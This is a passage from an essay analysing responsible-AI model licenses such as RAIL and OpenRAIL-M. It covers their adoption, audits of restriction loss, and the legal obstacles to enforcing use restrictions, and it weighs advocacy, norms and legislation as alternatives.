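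Villa had foreseen the growth. He expected Stable Diffusion and BLOOM to be hard to avoid, as Linux was for lawyers who disliked the GPL, and Hugging Face offered RAIL in its license menu. In June 2025, 28,613 of the models had the Stable Diffusion license. Many of these were presumably modified versions of Stable Diffusion, whose makers had to keep the restrictions whether or not they would have chosen them.

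### Adoption without compliance

A license label on a repository does not show that anyone follows the terms, and several audits suggest that the restrictions often get lost. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, traced 133,812 descendants of models with ethical-use restrictions. The share that still visibly carried restrictions halved about every 1.3 steps of derivation. After one step, the public record was clear enough to audit for only 38% of the models. The company's translation model could therefore have an Apache label and still descend from a model with a medical ban.

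More restrictions disappear when developers build models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models' licenses with those of about 136,000 software repositories that use them. They classified 35.5% of the links between models and repositories as violations. In 84.9% of those violations, a permissive license had replaced a machine learning license, a category that includes both RAIL and Llama licenses. The same group's later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), found that 314 of 321 applications using BigCode's StarCoder model had dropped its license category.

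These figures probably overstate the number of breaches, because the audits compare labels. A developer who puts a permissive license on their own code and has the program fetch the model from Hugging Face arguably doesn't distribute the model. Even so, a user who reads only the application's license would not learn of the restrictions.

### Standard clauses and a license generator

McDuff and colleagues accept that the variety of RAIL licenses confuses people. They interviewed four developers who had released projects under responsible AI licenses. One said that adapting a license would have taken expertise and resources the team lacked, and another said that people struggle to tell the licenses apart.

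Their answer is "standardized customization." A developer would use an online generator to choose what the license covers, accept a mandatory core of restrictions, and add others from menus grouped by field, such as health or privacy. Icons at the top of the license would show which fields it restricts. They also suggest a scanner that checks the licenses of a project's components and works out which clauses apply. The RAIL initiative now offers a generator.

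In 2023, Meeker complained that companies have to review each source-available license individually because so few are standardized. Standard clauses would address this, since lawyers could learn a clause once and recognize it elsewhere. A standard medical clause with the oversight exception from McDuff and colleagues' summary would let the hospital company sell a supervised product. But the menus still allow many combinations, and using a generator does not settle whether a particular explanation counts as medical advice.

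## Enforcing the restrictions, and other ways to prevent harm

Suppose a small lab releases an image generator under the Stable Diffusion license. Realistic pictures of a town councillor taking a bribe that never happened then appear online. The license forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others," and the lab suspects that someone used it to make the pictures. To stop this person, the lab has to trace the pictures to its model, identify the user, show that it has a legal right in the weights, prove a breach, and persuade a court to order a useful remedy.

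Meeker concluded in 2019 that ethos licensing "is not an effective tool to control behavior." Her argument concerned only the remedy, the last step in enforcement, but the earlier steps are at least as difficult.

### Detecting the use and identifying the user

A lab receives no reports from a model that runs on someone's own computer. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) support RAIL licenses, but in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* they describe the tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking." Companies that monitor open source code rely on automated scans, manual reviews and reports from the community. A scan can show that a product contains RAIL-licensed code, but it is less likely to show how people use the product.

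McDuff and colleagues think two newer techniques could help track violations in the future. Fingerprinting marks a model so that its owner can recognize a copy, and watermarking hides a signal in the model's output. The lab would have had to add the watermark before releasing the model, and a user who has the weights can try to remove it. McDuff and colleagues expect academic groups and small organizations to struggle most with enforcement, and suggest a public forum where people could report violations. The lab would probably first hear of the pictures through a complaint from the councillor.

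The lab then needs to find out who the user is. In the United States, it can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the social network to disclose the account's records. This fails if the user hid their identity well, and the person who posted the pictures may not have made them.

### Copyright in the weights

The lab can only license rights it has. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argue that US copyright probably does not protect model weights.

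Henderson and Lemley start from the rule that copyright requires a human author. In its 2023 guidance on AI-generated works, the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, because the user describes the picture but the machine determines how to carry out the description. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets each of the model's billions of weights. The weights are also functional, and copyright does not cover a process or method of operation.

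The lab could reply that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, but nobody writes the weights in any form. They are predicting how a court would rule, and a court might not extend the Copyright Office's guidance to weights, because that guidance dealt with output.

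The lab could try to rely on copyright in its training data or its software instead. It probably collected most of the data from the internet and does not own it. A collection of data can have its own copyright if someone selected the contents creatively, but this would rarely give the lab a claim over the model. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but users can easily run the weights with other software.

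In her 2023 slides, Meeker argued that training a model probably does not infringe copyright in the data, because models are not software. She did not discuss whether copyright protects the weights themselves. If it doesn't, the lab is in a worse position than she assumed in her remarks about copyright remedies.

### Copyright infringement or breach of contract

Even if the lab has a copyright, a user can break the license without infringing the copyright. A user who breaks a condition of the license is copying without permission, which is infringement, but if the user breaks a covenant, or promise, the lab has only a contract claim. Two US appeals court decisions show how courts distinguish conditions from covenants.

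*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned open source software for model railroads. A competitor had copied files without the credits and notices of changes that the license required. The Federal Circuit held that terms like these are enforceable copyright conditions.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the terms of the online game World of Warcraft banned bots, which are programs that play the game automatically. The Ninth Circuit held that players who used a bot broke a covenant but did not infringe copyright. Breaking a term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a software owner could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement.

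The ban on defamation is more like the ban on bots in *MDY*, because generating a false picture of a councillor copies no more of the model than generating any other picture. BigCode's license describes compliance with its restrictions as a condition, but under *MDY* that wording would not support an infringement claim unless the breach also involved one of copyright's exclusive rights. The lab would have a better infringement claim against someone who redistributed the model without the restrictions, because distribution is an exclusive right. The duty to pass on the restrictions may therefore be easier to enforce than the restrictions themselves.

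The lab would probably have to sue for breach of contract over the pictures themselves. That claim requires an agreement with the user, but not a copyright. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted with a click, and anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion from its official repository now has to accept the terms this way. But Henderson and Lemley point out that other people regularly upload copies with the terms changed or missing. A user who took one of those copies has no contract with the lab, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

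Federal copyright law may also override the contract claim. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected the social network X's attempt to use its terms to stop a company from copying public posts. The judge objected that X was setting up a "private copyright system" for material it did not own. Courts elsewhere in the country are more willing to enforce such terms. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are the most likely to fail, and that responsible-use terms have a better chance because they address harms other than copying. A ban on defamation has a fairly good chance of being enforced because it protects reputations.

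The councillor might want to enforce the license personally. Mitchell asked in January 2023 whether a person harassed with an OpenRAIL-M model could sue under the license, and found no answer in the text. Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes open source software, argued in a case against the television maker Vizio that people who buy a product can enforce the GPL even though they didn't write the code. Meeker warned in her slides that this theory could lead to frequent, uncoordinated lawsuits and make companies more wary of open source. Applied to a RAIL license, however, it would allow the person with the strongest reason to sue to do so.

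### Are the restrictions too vague?

In July 2023 the lawyer Kate Downing published a post titled *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible."* She wrote that vagueness would probably make some RAIL restrictions unenforceable. She also raised copyright misuse, a defense against owners who use a copyright to control things it does not cover. For the rest of the post, she assumed that the terms were enforceable and outlined two ways to close the gaps in RAIL licenses' enforcement provisions.

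Mitchell, in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, replied that contract law has no rule against vagueness. Courts refuse to enforce vague criminal laws because people must obey them whether they agree or not, but people choose their contracts. When a contract is unclear, the court normally decides what the words mean, often with a dictionary. It can void the whole contract if it is so unclear that the two sides may never have made a deal, but this is rare and would leave the user with no license.

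This answers Downing's point about vagueness as far as contract law goes. A court would have little trouble with "defame," because defamation law already defines it. "Disparage" is broader and might cover a harsh but truthful cartoon of the councillor. If Mitchell is correct, a court would interpret the word rather than ignore it, so the cartoonist could not be sure of winning. Vagueness could still hurt the lab, since Henderson and Lemley expect courts to look harder at vague terms when deciding whether copyright law overrides a contract.

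Mitchell also argued that companies do not treat vague terms as void. IBM, for example, repeatedly asked for waivers from the license that requires users to do "Good, not Evil." These requests are good evidence that vague terms affect behavior, but they also support Meeker's complaint about the burden on honest users, because a company careful enough to ask for a waiver is not the kind of user the restriction was meant to stop.

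The choice of clauses matters too. By May 2025 people had made 308 licenses with the RAIL initiative's generator, and McDuff and colleagues found that only 24% included the optional ban on defaming or harassing others. All 308 included a mandatory ban on altering a person's appearance without consent, which would cover the pictures of the councillor whether or not they were defamatory. The Stable Diffusion license doesn't include this ban.

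### What a court could order

In 2019 Meeker wrote that if an ethos license imposes conditions, "the only real remedy" is an injunction, a court order not to use the software. Meeker described the remedies differently in 2023, writing that copyright remedies "may be all that are available, and they are only economic remedies."

Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because an injunction is an order to stop doing something, while an economic remedy is normally money. US copyright law provides both, so each statement is incomplete. They are consistent if "economic" refers to the interest copyright protects, the owner's interest in exploiting the work, but the slide is too brief to show whether she meant this. Both statements reflect her 2019 point that a license condition cannot compel good behavior. A court could order the user to stop running the model or to pay the lab, but neither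 order would restore the councillor's reputation.

An injunction would achieve little here, because the user could switch to another image generator and the pictures would stay online. The lab could not demand their removal as the owner of their copyright, because the license claims no rights in the model's output. Damages would be small, since the lab gave the model away and would struggle to show a loss. Mitchell adds that a licensor can collect only what the violator has, so it may get little more than a promise to stop.

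An injunction against using the model could be a serious threat to a company that sells a product built on it, because the company would have to withdraw the product or rebuild it around another model. Meeker's claim about remedies is therefore weaker for businesses than for anonymous individuals.

Paragraph 7 of OpenRAIL-M lets the licensor restrict violating uses remotely, which could avoid the need to go to court. A lab that runs the model on its own servers can close the user's account, as OpenAI did to a developer who had used its model to imitate the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. If the user has downloaded the weights, the lab can restrict their use remotely only if it built a way to do so into the software, and the user can avoid that by running the weights with different software.

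Computer crime law is unlikely to fill this gap. Henderson and Lemley concluded that a user who removes a model's filter for sexual images would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because the user already has lawful access to the whole model.

The councillor has a simpler claim than the lab. Defamation law applies whichever model made the pictures, and does not depend on copyright in the weights or on a chain of licenses. The councillor still has to find the user, but can then seek compensation for the actual harm.

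### The record of enforcement

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms. They considered Stable Diffusion a perfect test case, because its licenses prohibit harassment and many people have used the model to make sexual images of others without consent. In the closest example to enforcement they found, Meta used copyright takedown notices in 2023 to try to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

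Public authorities have acted without relying on a license. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney used California's law against unfair business practices to sue the operators of websites that made such images with modified open models.

The licenses may have an effect even without lawsuits. Meeker noted in her slides that most enforcement of open source licenses is informal, and a private warning leaves no court record. Mitchell argued that a credible threat of enforcement can deter people who read the terms and know they could be found. But the threat becomes less credible the longer nobody carries it out. Henderson and Lemley suggest that large AI companies might hold back from enforcing their terms partly because they collect training data from other people's websites, often against the sites' terms, and do not want courts to take such terms more seriously.

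Some developers have decided against use restrictions for this reason. One is EleutherAI, a group that releases open models for research. MoFo's *SXSW Retrospective*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 panel, reports that EleutherAI's head of policy, Aviya Skowron, said the group does not impose use policies because it often could not enforce them, and relies on social pressure among developers instead.

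Mitchell thought a stronger license could require developers who build on a model to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original licensor, and could give victims a clear right to sue. These changes would settle who may enforce the restrictions, but they would not help anyone find an anonymous user. They would also create more work for companies that comply, which is the burden Meeker objects to.

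### Advocacy

In Meeker's view, "good old-fashioned advocacy" works better than licensing. Her main example is Chef, a company that makes software for managing servers. In September 2019 a former employee learned that Chef had a contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. In protest, he deleted Chef Sugar, an open source add-on in his personal repository. This broke some customers' systems, but Chef quickly restored the code elsewhere. The controversy continued until Chef promised not to renew its ICE contracts. Meeker called the takedown "ultimately toothless" and credited Chef's promise to the advocacy around the takedown, mostly by the wider community.

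This is weak evidence against licensing, because the developer did not enforce a license term. He withdrew access to his code, and the license allowed Chef to restore it. The takedown also drew attention to the contract, so it may have helped the campaign that Meeker credits. The episode does show that developers have little control over code that others have already copied, and the same is true of model weights.

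Her other example is the Anti-996 License, which started a wide discussion of working hours, though she does not report that any employer changed its hours. People were discussing a license, so in this case licensing was a form of advocacy. Her description of ethos licensing as "a publicity stunt" is therefore less damaging than it sounds, since she thinks publicity is what works.

Mitchell replied in 2019 that activists can use both licenses and other methods. Labor and human rights campaigners used other methods long before software licenses existed. He compared licensors to conference organizers, who can argue for good behavior and also expel people who break the code of conduct. Copyright is the main leverage the law gives an individual developer, and he saw no reason to give it up.

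He considered Meeker's point about ineffectiveness her strongest, and agreed that some violations are not worth pursuing. But a licensor who enforces the terms where possible may still achieve a lot, especially if the users of greatest concern are public companies. This is a good argument for restrictions such as the ban on predicting crime, which a company would break openly by selling a product. Neither enforcement nor advocacy does much to help the councillor, because an anonymous account has no customers or reputation to protect.

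### Licenses as carriers of norms

RAIL proponents also defend the licenses on grounds that do not depend on lawsuits. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), a member of the RAIL initiative, describes a license in *Responsible AI Licenses* as a way to spread norms. Developers understand what the GPL requires, and most follow it without studying the legal text. Muñoz Ferrandis expects use restrictions to become familiar the same way as they pass from one license to the next. Everyone who redistributes a model can enforce the restrictions, but "enforcement is not a duty."

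Some evidence supports this. Henderson and Lemley say that machine learning researchers tend to take license terms seriously, and cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts that a court would not enforce. They consider this partly harmful, because the terms can discourage researchers from testing models for safety while bad actors ignore them. The audits of model repositories also count against the theory, since a license can't spread a norm if developers drop the restrictions after a step or two.

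A developer can promote norms without a restrictive license, as EleutherAI does through social pressure. Microsoft released its Phi models under an open source license and, in separate guidance, asks users to obey the law and take care in high-risk uses. Such guidance has no legal force, but it avoids most of the compliance work that Meeker criticizes. If RAIL is valuable mainly for its message, developers can publish that message outside the license.

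### Legislation

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures than AI companies decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute binds everyone, including people who never saw a license, and public authorities can enforce it when the model's developer has no interest in doing so. One advantage of licenses is that they can forbid some hate speech and disinformation that lawmakers can't ban because the US Constitution protects free speech.

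California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires large AI developers to embed hidden marks in generated content to identify its source, and to include a term in their licenses that obliges licensees to keep this function. A developer that learns of a violation must revoke the license within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will have much effect if the licenses are unenforceable. However, the act itself requires licensees to stop using the system once they lose the license, so that duty does not depend on copyright in the weights.

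In her June 2023 proposal on open weights, Meeker also encouraged people to help make laws on the proper use of AI. In the 2026 Stanford interview, she doubted that governments could exercise fine-grained control over models.

These positions are compatible if the laws she had in mind govern what people do with AI. A law against publishing fake pictures of a real person, for example, applies to the person who publishes them and does not require the government to control how any model works. This distinction also fits Meeker's 2019 essay, which compared the freedom to use software to free speech and objected to moral judgments that restrain it in advance. The positions would conflict if she had wanted detailed rules for the models themselves, but her 2023 proposal did not specify what the laws should contain.
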